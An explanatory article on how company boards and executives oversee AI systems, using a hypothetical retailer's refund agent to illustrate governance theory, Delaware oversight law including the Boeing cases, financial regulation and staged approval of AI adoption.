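# How boards and executives oversee AI systems

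## What does it mean for a board to oversee AI?

A company's board of directors is responsible for the company as a whole. Shareholders elect the directors, which is a basic ownership right under the OECD's principles of corporate governance. The directors appoint the chief executive, meet several times a year and do much of their detailed work in committees. An audit committee, for example, examines the accounts and the controls behind them and reports to the full board. Most US boards have eight to twelve directors and three or four committees, according to The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition* (2025). The chief executive and the other senior managers, known as the company's executives, run it from day to day and report to the board.

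An AI system is software that uses patterns in data to produce predictions, text or decisions, whereas older software followed rules a programmer had written. Many AI systems only inform a person's decision. For example, the software estimates how likely it is that a customer's complaint is genuine, and a clerk decides what to do. An AI agent also takes the action, such as paying the refund, changing the record or sending the letter.

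A board oversees AI much as it oversees anything else too large and detailed for directors to handle themselves. It approves the strategy, the decisions the company hands to AI, and the amount of risk the company accepts, and then checks that practice matches what it approved.

A hypothetical online retailer receives 40,000 refund requests a day, averaging £60 each, and uses an AI agent to settle them. The agent reads the customer's message and the order record, decides whether the claim is valid, and pays or refuses it. It handles £2.4 million in claims a day, and employees never see most of them.

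### Managing decisions and controlling them

In a large company the people who take the decisions are mostly not the people who bear the gains and losses. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means first documented this separation of ownership and control in 1932, as Ma and Shleifer recount in *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (2025), and they saw the chief danger in managers who enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked why companies built this way survive at all. Their answer starts from four steps that make up any decision, which at the retailer might run as follows:

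- Initiation: someone makes a proposal. The head of customer service suggests that an AI agent settle refunds.
- Ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead. The board approves the plan, with conditions.
- Implementation: someone carries out the choice. The executives buy the agent, configure it and switch it on.
- Monitoring: someone measures how the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly. The board studies the results and takes them into account when it sets executive pay.

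Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation together as decision management, because the same people usually propose a thing and carry it out. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control. They hypothesise that where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, the organisations that survive separate management from control, so that nobody has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. A shopkeeper who owns the shop does not need this separation, because mistakes cost the shopkeeper's own money.

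In a large organisation, the board does not also manage because the detailed information that good decisions need is scattered among many people and hard to pass on. It is more efficient to let the people who have that information propose and carry out decisions, while others at each higher level control those decisions, up to the board. Fama and Jensen say the board's essential powers are to hire, fire and pay the top managers and to ratify and monitor important decisions. Giving these powers to a group helps prevent any one person at the top from both managing and controlling. Fama and Jensen found similar arrangements in listed companies, large professional partnerships, mutual funds and insurers, and non-profit bodies, which is decent support for the idea. But they inferred that the separation works from the survival of organisations that use it, and did not measure whether companies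 that separate the two functions more strictly do better.

The principle applies even to routine tasks. Fama and Jensen cite the auditors' rule that an employee who sends out bills should have no part in receiving or recording the payments. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that settles refunds should not also write the only record the company uses to judge whether the refunds were right.

An AI agent fits the scheme less well than a clerk does, for two reasons. First, monitoring as Fama and Jensen define it includes rewards, and a company can't withhold a bonus or promotion from an agent, so the consequences have to fall on the people who chose the agent and set its limits. Second, boards also rely on what Fama and Jensen call mutual monitoring, the knowledge that colleagues easily pick up about one another's work. Refund clerks who share a room soon learn who approves claims without checking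 them. A single agent that handles every claim has no colleagues, so the company will know only as much about its habits as someone arranged to log.

### Formal and real authority

A board can have the right to approve a decision without controlling it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They argue that real authority goes to whoever has the information.

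Their model has a superior and a subordinate, and their first example is a board and its management. The two can choose among several projects that look alike at the start, at least one of which would turn out badly. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the project that is best for her. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends the project he likes best, perhaps because it helps his career or needs less work. She accepts it because his choice benefits her on average, while a blind choice of her own could be disastrous. When the superior is poorly informed, the subordinate therefore has the real authority, even though she could overrule him at any time.

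The reasoning fits in one line. Let p be the probability that the superior is informed and q the probability that the subordinate is. Let B be the profit from the project she would choose, and let a, the congruence between the two, be the fraction of B she can expect from the project he would choose. Leaving out the cost of her own effort, she can expect

pB + (1 − p)qaB.

Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose that directors understand one AI proposal in twenty well enough to judge it (p = 0.05), while management understands nine in ten (q = 0.9). Management's preference then settles 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of the proposals. If management's favourites are worth 80% of the best project's value, B, the company can expect 73% of B. If they are worth only half, perhaps because executives want to be seen running an ambitious AI programme, the company can expect 48%. Directors who learned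 enough to judge one proposal in four would raise that to 59%, provided that management kept investigating as hard as before. Aghion and Tirole doubt that it would, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to do the work. In their account, superiors must give up some control to encourage initiative, and even a well-designed organisation leaves them overloaded.

Overload and urgency both shift real authority downwards. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who take no interest until the papers arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. AI makes this worse because the information starts further from the board. The supplier knows how it trained the model behind the refund agent, the retailer's engineers know what instructions they gave it, the executives know what the engineers told them, and the board has a few pages from the executives. This distance from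 the information is the main difficulty for a board overseeing AI, and formal powers do not remove it.

Aghion and Tirole built their model for non-routine decisions, in which a subordinate investigates and then makes a recommendation. It describes the board's approval of the refund agent well but offers little guidance on the 40,000 refunds that follow every day.

### Why the board cannot review the cases

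If directors tried to make up for thin information by reviewing cases themselves, they could cover only a small fraction of them. At two minutes each, one day's 40,000 refunds would take 1,333 hours to review, or a full eight-hour day for 167 people. Ten directors who each gave the company 250 hours a year would have 2,500 hours together. Even if they spent all of that time on refunds, they would review only 75,000 cases, which is less than two days' refunds and about half of one per cent of the year's 14.6 million.

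The figure of 250 hours is realistic, if a little low for a listed company today. Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, reports for the National Association of Corporate Directors, a US membership body, that the time independent directors spend each year rose over a decade from under 250 hours to more than 300. The *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) by Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits directors, gives 242 hours for US public companies and 148 for private ones. An undated edition of the same survey gives 321 for public companies, based on a follow-up with only 95 directors. The choice of figure makes little difference, since the ten directors could review 1.8 days' refunds at 242 hours each and 2.4 days' at 321.

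Boards also cannot solve the problem by working longer hours. Directors of very large US companies already name AI as one reason the job takes longer, according to EY's *What directors are saying about AI*, and Sikora points out that a director who puts in many more hours begins to look less independent of management. Nor have boards grown, as their average size has stayed at about ten since at least 2017.

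Boards did not read refund cases when clerks settled them either. But 167 clerks make different mistakes, many of which offset one another, whereas one agent makes the same mistake in every similar case until somebody corrects it. If a software update makes the agent slightly more lenient, so that it pays one claim in a hundred that it would previously have refused, the cost is £24,000 a day, or nearly £8.8 million a year. Each of those refunds might look reasonable to a director who read it, and the loss is visible only in the totals. A board therefore learns more from the trend in the share of claims paid than from individual files.

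### Three levels of oversight

Having a person approve each refund in advance would defeat the purpose of using an AI agent. A company therefore has to approve whole classes of decisions and check the agent's work at more than one level of the organization.

| Level | Who | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and limits | The board | Approves that an agent may settle refunds, which claims it may not touch, and how much loss from wrong refunds the company will bear |
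| Controls | The executives | Build a cap into the payment system, route unusual claims to staff, name the person who can stop the agent, report results to the board |
| Individual actions | Staff and monitoring software | Check samples and flagged cases, correct errors, pass patterns upwards |

At the fashion retailer ASOS, the board sets the risk appetite and reviews the controls that keep the business within it, according to ASOS's *Our governance*. Guidance for directors also separates oversight from management. Boards should neither manage AI nor replace executive judgment, according to *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG and the business school INSEAD. In NACD's *AI and Board Governance* (2023), the board makes sure that management is monitoring and reducing the risks, but does not do the monitoring itself. Both documents rest on professional experience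 (KPMG and INSEAD consulted more than 25 board members) and offer no evidence that companies that follow them come to less harm.

ISO/IEC (2022) sets out the fullest division of labour between the board and management in international standard 38507, which gives guidance on the governance of AI use to organisations of any size or kind. The standard addresses the "governing body", which in a company is the board. The governing body sets the organisation's purpose and approves the strategies for achieving it. It remains accountable for everything the organisation does, including decisions made through AI, and cannot delegate that accountability or shift it onto the AI system. Its members should learn about AI in general terms, weigh the intended uses against the organisation's risk appetite, and make sure they have the means to oversee those uses, for instance through more AI-related skills,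 more frequent reviews or stronger committees. Management chooses particular tools within the governing body's guidance. ISO/IEC also stresses that humans do the governing and that management puts the policies into effect.

Policies written for people may not work when an AI system applies them. ISO/IEC gives the example of an instruction to defer a credit repayment "until after the holidays", which a colleague would understand but an AI system might not carry out correctly. A refund policy that tells staff to be generous with loyal customers has the same weakness. Staff filled in the meaning for years without anyone noticing, so a board that approves an agent under the old wording is relying on a policy that specifies less than the board thinks.

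Guidance differs somewhat on who should determine which decisions require human involvement. KPMG and INSEAD say the board should ask management to define those decisions and then challenge the answer. ISO/IEC says the governing body itself should give major consideration to the point at which a system stops presenting options and starts acting on its own. The two approaches can be reconciled if management draws up the list and the board approves it. If the board only receives the list for information, executives control the most important limit on the system.

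### The decisions a board keeps

Boards keep a few individual decisions for themselves because a mistake would be very large or hard to undo. British listed companies record these decisions in a formal schedule, which the UK Corporate Governance Code calls for, according to the Chartered Governance Institute's *Matters reserved for the board*. Future plc's *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2025), from a media company, includes long-term strategy, moves into new businesses or regions, and the annual operating and capital budgets. Some entries set a monetary threshold. SES Water's *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2023) includes litigation that involves more than £1 million or is otherwise material to the company. Directors can delegate specific powers to a committee, but under ASOS's *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2026), the whole board must approve the delegation and the committee's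 terms of reference.

Few of these entries mention AI, and most do not need to. If the retailer wants to buy the firm that makes its refund agent, the decision reaches the board as an acquisition. If it wants to commit a large part of its capital budget to one supplier, the decision reaches the board as capital spending. The settlement of a major lawsuit over wrongly refused refunds also goes to the board. The board also keeps the role Fama and Jensen give it of appointing and dismissing the chief executive, who answers to it for all of the company's AI.

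Schedules that sort decisions by price can miss the irreversible ones. Letting the agent pay refunds without a clerk's approval may cost almost nothing on the day, as may closing the department that used to settle them. But the first decision removes prior human review from £2.4 million of claims a day, and the second disperses staff the retailer could not quickly rehire. Both belong on the board's agenda whatever they cost. Keeping that agenda short also helps, because, as Aghion and Tirole observe, a superior who is known to step in only on important matters gives subordinates a reason to use their initiative on the rest.

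## What do the law and regulators require of directors?

Company law requires much less of directors than the ISO/IEC standard or the guidance from KPMG and INSEAD recommends. In Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are incorporated, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they made no real attempt at it or knowingly ignored a serious problem. Financial regulators in the EU, the UK and Singapore require more. They list some of the work a board must do, and UK regulators can fine a named manager who did not take reasonable steps.

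### The duty of oversight in Delaware

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million in the mid-1990s over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. William Allen, who then led the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, approved a settlement in 1996. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that shows them whether it is obeying the law. He did not expect many such suits to succeed, and *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes his description of the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

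Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* sets out two ways directors can breach the duty. They can fail to set up a reasonable reporting system, or they can have one and consciously fail to monitor it or respond to red flags. A red flag is a warning of illegality or serious harm clear enough that knowingly ignoring it would be bad faith. If nobody at the online retailer arranged for the board to hear whether the refund agent follows consumer law, the directors would risk a claim that they had no reporting system. If they received repeated reports that the agent was refusing refunds the law requires, and did nothing, they would risk a claim that they had ignored a red flag.

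Both kinds of claim need proof of bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court settled this in 2006 in Stone v. Ritter, a case about AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the claim because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, and the system's failure did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith. The court also placed oversight under the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have done so, and a shareholder who can prove only that the directors were careless therefore usually recovers nothing.

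Courts dismissed almost all oversight claims until Marchand v. Barnhill in 2019. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had arrangements for food safety, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed, reasoning that a company that makes only ice cream needs a board-level system for a risk so central to its business. The ruling made it easier for oversight claims to survive a motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

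Plaintiffs who survive a motion to dismiss are still far from winning. The Blue Bell case went to trial only in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said that directors' testimony about the company's reporting system, or lack of one, raised the court's eyebrows, but it considered a win for the directors highly probable.

In 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in litigation over sexual harassment at McDonald's, that a company's officers, like its directors, owe a duty of oversight. An officer's duty covers the officer's own area, and liability requires bad faith, as it does for directors. Matera thinks this matters particularly for AI, because the officers in charge of compliance, technology or risk work closer to the systems than directors do and should pass warnings up. Claims against officers now survive motions to dismiss with some regularity.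 One against both directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent survived in September 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026).

### The two Boeing cases

Morgan Zurn decided two oversight suits against Boeing's directors, five years apart, and reached opposite results. In both, shareholders sued on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to Boeing. Shareholders may do this only if the board could not fairly decide whether to sue, for instance because too many of its members face a substantial likelihood of liability. When deciding whether the shareholders may sue, the judge takes well-pleaded allegations as true, so a claim that survives has not been proved.

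The earlier suit followed the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. It survived because the plaintiffs alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aeroplane safety and received no regular reports on it, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that Zurn let the claims against the directors proceed in September 2021 but dismissed those against the officers. The parties then settled, and Boeing agreed to create a safety committee of independent directors and to separate the posts of chief executive and chair.

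In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. To reach some defective rivets, workers had removed the four bolts that held the plug in place, and nobody had put the bolts back.

| | 737 MAX suit | Door-plug suit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Door plug lost at 15,000 feet, eight minor injuries |
| Board committee for safety | None | Met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
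| Safety at board meetings | No regular reporting | Discussed at every meeting |
| Main allegation | No reporting system, and a warning ignored | Dozens of red flags ignored |
| Outcome | Claims against directors survived in 2021, then settled for $237.5 million | All claims dismissed on 13 August 2026 |

The shareholders in the later suit obtained the board's papers and based their case on them. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) reports that the safety committee received a register of safety and quality risks, reports on incidents in service with Boeing's view of the causes, updates on the channel through which employees could raise concerns, and special reports on matters such as repairs to earlier defects. The audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks. Management usually said what it was doing about each problem. To reduce the debris that workers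 left inside aircraft, for example, it used a physical version of a seeded-error test, in which inspectors searched for objects placed there on purpose.

The shareholders argued, over 95 pages, that nearly every one of these updates was a red flag. Zurn disagreed. As Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, summarise the ruling, a warning counts only if it meets four conditions:

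- It makes the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.
- The directors actually saw it.
- It points to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.
- It concerns more than the routine business risks that a board is entitled to manage as it thinks best.

Most of the warnings did not meet the last two conditions. Reports of an inexperienced workforce, late parts and supplier defects described ordinary manufacturing risks, and reports about stray debris and unapproved parts had little to do with missing bolts. The warnings about "stamping" were probably the hardest for the directors. Stamping is the procedure workers use to certify that a step is complete and to record parts removed and replaced. Compliance reports in 2022 and 2023 described stamping failures that had gone on for years, and the workers who opened the door plug made no record of removing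 the bolts. Zurn held that even these reports did not show that the board needed to act, because management was working on the problem and telling the board about it.

The test is demanding for a good reason, since directors might ask for fewer reports if every candid one could later serve as evidence of disloyalty. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represented Boeing and the individual defendants, present it in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* as an application of settled principles. Yim and colleagues think it takes a narrower view of liability than other recent cases, above all the 2025 ruling on Regions Bank. In that case, the court allowed a claim against directors who had learned of illegal practices and let them continue for a year and a half while the bank worked out how to replace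 the revenue.

### Oversight claims about AI

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported in June that there was still no final decision. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a suit filed in a California federal court in November 2026. It accuses the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, of ignoring red flags that the company was unlawfully training AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints. These are only allegations so far. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick did rule against a company over false claims about its AI in spring 2026, but that was a fraud case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026).

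The existing cases still allow some predictions. If an update makes the refund agent too lenient and the retailer loses £8.8 million in a year, that is a business loss, and an oversight claim would almost certainly fail. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds that customers are legally owed, the company is breaking the law. Directors who learn of this and order a prompt correction should be safe, even if the correction takes several attempts. If they instead keep the agent running for another year because the refusals save money, they would look much more like the board of Regions Bank.

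### Choices about adopting AI

Many board decisions about AI are business decisions, which courts review under the business judgment rule. If directors act in good faith, with reasonable care, and in the honest belief that a decision serves the company, the rule protects them from liability and a court will not replace their judgment with its own. In Delaware, directors fail the requirement of reasonable care only if they were grossly negligent in informing themselves. If the retailer's board studies a trial of the refund agent before deciding, the rule therefore protects it whether it approves the agent and loses money or rejects the agent and sees a competitor cut its costs.

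Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that AI weakens the case for courts deferring to directors' decisions. Courts defer because directors have the information, understand the context and actually make the decision, even when it is wrong. That justification weakens if a board follows the output of an AI system it does not understand and cannot question. Deference might then protect directors who have in effect stopped deciding.

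Montagnani and Passador find their closest legal support in cases about advisers. Delaware courts have criticised boards that relied on investment bankers with conflicts of interest and did not question them properly. Montagnani and Passador expect future courts to require similar diligence about AI systems, especially where a supplier's commercial interests differ from the company's. They would keep the business judgment rule for boards that can point to records of real deliberation, a procedure for dealing with strange outputs, and regular review of how the company governs its AI. They also warn that a board might fall short of its duties if it refuses to use AI for compliance after doing so has become standard.

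The argument is strongest where the board itself relies on AI, for example when it accepts a model's valuation of an acquisition target. It is weaker for the refund agent, because the board does not decide individual refunds and can decide to adopt the agent without relying on AI. The comparison with bankers is also imperfect, because those advisers stood to gain from particular outcomes, and an AI system can be hard to understand without any such conflict. Montagnani and Passador argue for what the law should be, and they identify no ruling in which a court withdrew deference because directors could not question an AI system.

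### When AI does the monitoring

A company may also use AI to watch for problems. Banks use it to look for money laundering, and the retailer might use it to sort customer complaints and send the serious ones to a compliance officer. The AI then helps determine which warnings reach the board.

Matera argues that this leaves the legal standard unchanged. Directors do not have to understand how a model works internally or guarantee that it performs well, and if a warning never appeared, they did not consciously ignore it. But the way they show good faith does change. They should know where the company relies on AI for monitoring, put a manager in charge of it, receive regular reports on its performance and limits, and have a way for anomalies to reach them. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on officers and experts, but Matera thinks this will give little protection to a board that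 delegates the whole task and never reviews it.

In a fuller summary of the same research for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera gives several signs that the monitoring itself has stopped working: a model whose performance deteriorates, a fall in the number of alerts, and a gap between what the system finds and what regulators or whistleblowers report. If the retailer's complaint-sorting system raised 200 alerts a month last year and raises 50 now, customers may be happier or the system may be missing problems. If letters from the consumer regulator have doubled in the same period, the second explanation is much more likely. A court could infer bad faith if directors see both figures and do nothing.

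Other writers also think existing doctrine is enough. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* applies the ordinary principles to AI and concludes that scattered checks at operating level are insufficient, because the board needs a view of AI risk across the whole company. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar case for the duty to act in the company's best interests, which exists in various forms across the common-law world. The duty is broadly worded and covers every corporate decision, so it can cover decisions about AI. The article concedes that the duty is rarely enforced, and that employees who lose their jobs to AI have almost no way to enforce it. This seems the more serious weakness, since the doctrine can be applied to AI without much difficulty but few cases will test whether boards are following it.

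Other countries set a lower threshold for breach. A UK director must exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence, so carelessness alone is a breach. Australian law is similar. In 2011 an Australian court found that directors of the Centro property group had breached their duty by approving accounts that misclassified a very large amount of short-term debt, an error they should have noticed themselves. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, infer from such authorities that directors ought to know about harm from AI agents that staff use without approval, even if they don't. An "ought to know" test covers many boards that would not be liable under Delaware's test of conscious disregard. However, UK shareholders seldom sue directors on the company's behalf, so the stricter duty produces few judgments about large listed companies.

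### What financial regulators add

Regulators of banks and insurers can act without waiting for a shareholder to sue, and they tell boards in some detail what to do. Their rules would not bind the online retailer, but they show what a more demanding regime looks like.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers risks from all information technology, including AI systems. Article 5 gives a firm's "management body", in most cases its board, ultimate responsibility for managing those risks. The board must approve the firm's strategy for withstanding technology failures and set its tolerance for technology risk. It must also approve and review the continuity and audit plans, provide an adequate budget, and approve the policy on outside technology suppliers. Separate provisions require exit plans for those suppliers.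 Board members must train regularly to keep their knowledge current enough to understand and assess the risk, a requirement with no equivalent in Delaware law.

The UK's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, makes senior managers individually accountable. They include the chief executive, the chair and the directors who lead the main board committees, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager if it shows that he or she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. It does not have to show bad faith. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer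 platform in 2018, many could not reach their accounts, and the regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to establish that the supplier was ready. The same reasoning could apply to an executive who accepts a supplier's assurances about an AI agent. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to reduce the regime's administrative burden while keeping its focus on individual accountability.

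The Prudential Regulation Authority has also set principles for managing the risks of models, in force since May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles define a model broadly enough to include AI. The board must establish a framework for managing model risk and decide how much of that risk to accept, and a senior manager must take responsibility for putting the framework into practice. The regulator also expects directors to challenge the results of the most important models. To do so, they need to understand what those models can and cannot do, the conditions under which they work acceptably, and what would happen if they performed badly. This addresses much of Montagnani and Passador's worry, since it requires the understanding that they think deference depends on.

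The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The draft would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, and apply stricter controls to those rated higher. They would have 12 months to comply after the final version is issued. Such guidelines are not law in Singapore, but how well a firm follows them can affect the regulator's assessment of it.

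### Avoiding liability and overseeing well

Boeing's directors did everything Delaware law required of them between 2021 and 2024, but the company still delivered an aircraft with four bolts missing. After that aircraft's accident, an audit by the US aviation regulator found 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. A June 2023 report to the safety committee had shown that repair work on earlier defects was increasing. The board received the information and management described its remedies, but those for stamping had not brought meaningful improvement. Evidence that directors paid attention can be enough for a court to rule out bad faith, but a board that wants fewer defects also has to ask whether the remedies are working, and what it will do by a given date if they are not.

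Legal advice after the ruling focuses on record-keeping. Debevoise notes that Boeing's directors benefited from papers that recorded the diagnosis of each problem, the person responsible and the response. Directors would struggle to follow up on a problem without these records. But the retailer's board could minute a quarterly discussion of the refund agent, name a responsible executive, note that an improvement plan was under way, and be well defended in court even while the agent was still overpaying by £24,000 a day.

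## What is a board approving when it approves an AI strategy?

A board has more influence over the refund agent before the retailer buys it than at any later review. Once the refund department has closed and the supplier's contract has three years left, directors can ask for improvements but have few other options.

An AI strategy sets out where a company will use AI and what it expects to gain. Much of it is forecasts and ambitions, which management can easily revise next year. Five choices bind the company for longer, and the table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse.

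| Choice | At the retailer | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| How fast to go | Move all refunds to the agent in a month, or over a year | Postponing the next step, if any steps remain |
| Which work goes to AI | Give the agent every claim, or only small ones | Sending claims back to clerks, which takes days if they still work there and months if they don't |
| Build or buy | Employ engineers to build an agent, or license one | Writing off the development work, or paying to leave the contract |
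| How far to depend on a supplier | Keep the refund rules and records in the supplier's system, or in the retailer's own | Recreating them elsewhere while refunds continue |
| What happens to staff | Keep, retrain or dismiss the clerks | Hiring and training new ones, who will lack some of what the old ones knew |

These choices affect one another. Dismissing the clerks, for example, makes it expensive to take work back from the agent. A board can therefore keep its options open for longer by deciding about staff last.

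Buying is usually quicker than building, and McKinsey's article *The AI reckoning* expects companies that use AI only for selected tasks to prefer it. It suggests that directors ask how much competitive advantage the company is handing to the supplier. KPMG and INSEAD want the company to know which AI functions are critical to its continuity and competitiveness before it chooses between buying and building. Few customers pick a shop for its refund software, so the retailer can probably buy its refund agent safely, but it might want to build the system that sets its prices. A company that buys can limit its dependence through open architectures and interoperability standards, which KPMG and INSEAD mention. These make it easier to switch suppliers if one fails or the law stops it from supplying.

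### A paper that directors can refuse

When a strategy paper contains only one proposal, directors can't tell what the company would do if they said no, which puts them in the position of the poorly informed superior that Aghion and Tirole describe.

The retailer's paper should therefore include an option to automate less. Suppose that letting the agent settle every refund would save £5 million a year in wages. If the agent only recommended a decision and a clerk confirmed it in half the usual time, the saving would be £2.5 million, and the retailer would keep half its clerks and a human check on every refund. The board must then decide whether another £2.5 million a year is worth losing those clerks and that check, which directors can debate without understanding how the model works.

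To refuse the proposal with any confidence, or to approve it, they also need:

- the assumptions behind the expected gain, such as that the agent makes no more mistakes than the clerks, and the evidence for each;
- measures of quality as well as cost, and the names of the people who took them;
- the steps that the company could not undo within a year, and what undoing them would cost;
- the cost of waiting, in money per month;
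- the result that would lead management to withdraw the proposal.

At the retailer, each month's delay costs about £417,000 in lost savings. Boards often hear only a vaguer warning about falling behind. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said this risk drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. In the same survey, only one AI project in four had delivered its promised return. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the success rate may well be higher now. But a fear of falling behind does not help directors decide whether a five-month trial is worth £2 million in lost savings.

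### How hard to press for speed

The five principles that KPMG and INSEAD published in May 2026 treat excessive caution and excessive haste as comparable dangers. They cover strategy, technology, the workforce, trustworthy AI and the board's own work. Under the first, boards should guard against the company moving too slowly while competitors take its market share, and against it experimenting so fast that it neglects its best opportunities or fails to learn from what it tries. The company should also be able to scale its use of AI down as well as up. KPMG and INSEAD describe the principles as illustrative and do not present them as a minimum standard.

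McKinsey comes closer to saying that boards should press for faster adoption. It advises the boards of cautious companies to focus on the risk of inaction, and to ask whether management could catch up quickly once a competitor has proved that something works. It cites a 2025 MIT study in which companies whose boards understood digital technology and AI outperformed their peers by 10.9 percentage points in return on equity, but successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors. McKinsey also concedes that AI has not yet significantly improved performance at most companies. It blames problems such as incoherent strategy, which it thinks boards are well placed to fix. McKinsey and KPMG both sell advice on AI, so neither is a disinterested judge of how widely companies should adopt the technology.

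The argument for speed is sound when a company is gathering evidence or making choices it can easily reverse. A retailer that starts its trial this month instead of next year loses very little if the agent performs poorly, but the same argument does not justify dismissing the clerks early.

### Approving in stages

Under staged approval, the board approves funding and scope in steps. Before each step, it states what evidence would justify the next one and what result would end the project. McKinsey recommends written rules for when a pilot receives capital to expand. It describes a regional health-care system whose chief executive shows the board every AI pilot each quarter, so directors can ask whether weak ones are losing funding quickly enough.

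The retailer's board might approve the following plan:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to continue | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two months | Recommend decisions, while clerks decide every claim | Expert reviewers find it at least as accurate as the clerks | It repeatedly recommends refusing refunds that the law requires |
| 2. Three months | Settle a random half of claims under £50 | No more errors or complaints than in the clerks' half | Its error rate is a percentage point above the clerks' |
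| 3. Six months | Settle most claims, while the department shrinks only as people resign | The results hold through the January peak in returns | Errors or complaints exceed the stage 2 limits |
| 4. Separate decision | Settle most claims permanently | The board decides how many clerks to keep | |

Random assignment matters in the second stage because an agent that received only easy claims would look better than it is. The sample also has to be large enough. If clerks wrongly pay 3% of claims and the agent 4%, the difference is expensive across all refunds, but in samples of 500 claims each it would be about five errors, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers would have to check about 5,300 claims from each group.

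The people who run the trial should not also judge it, for the same reason Fama and Jensen give for separating management from control. It also helps if funding for the next stage lapses unless the board votes to release it. Otherwise a disappointing project can continue because nobody wants to be the one to end it.

A simplified calculation shows when a trial is worth its cost. Suppose that a full rollout costs £6 million. If it works, it saves £15 million over three years. If it fails, it saves nothing and costs another £10 million to undo, mostly for rehiring. A five-month trial costs £1 million, delays £2 million of savings, and reliably shows whether the agent works. Let p be the probability that it does. The expected gain, in millions of pounds, is then

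- rolling out at once: 15p − 10(1 − p) − 6 = 25p − 16
- trying it first: p(15 − 2 − 6) − 1 = 7p − 1.

If directors see a 60% chance that the agent works, rolling it out at once loses £1 million on average, while running a trial first gains £3.2 million. The trial is the better choice until they are about 83% sure that the agent works. If undoing a failed rollout cost nothing extra, that threshold would fall to about 63%. A trial is worth more when a decision is harder to reverse, but a board that is nearly certain should not insist on one.

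Real trials are less reliable than this one. A trial in a quiet month is weak evidence of how the system will perform in January, and the supplier may change the underlying model between stages, so that the earlier results come from a different system. Models also improve quickly, so the result of a failed trial may be out of date within months, and the board should set a date for trying again.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

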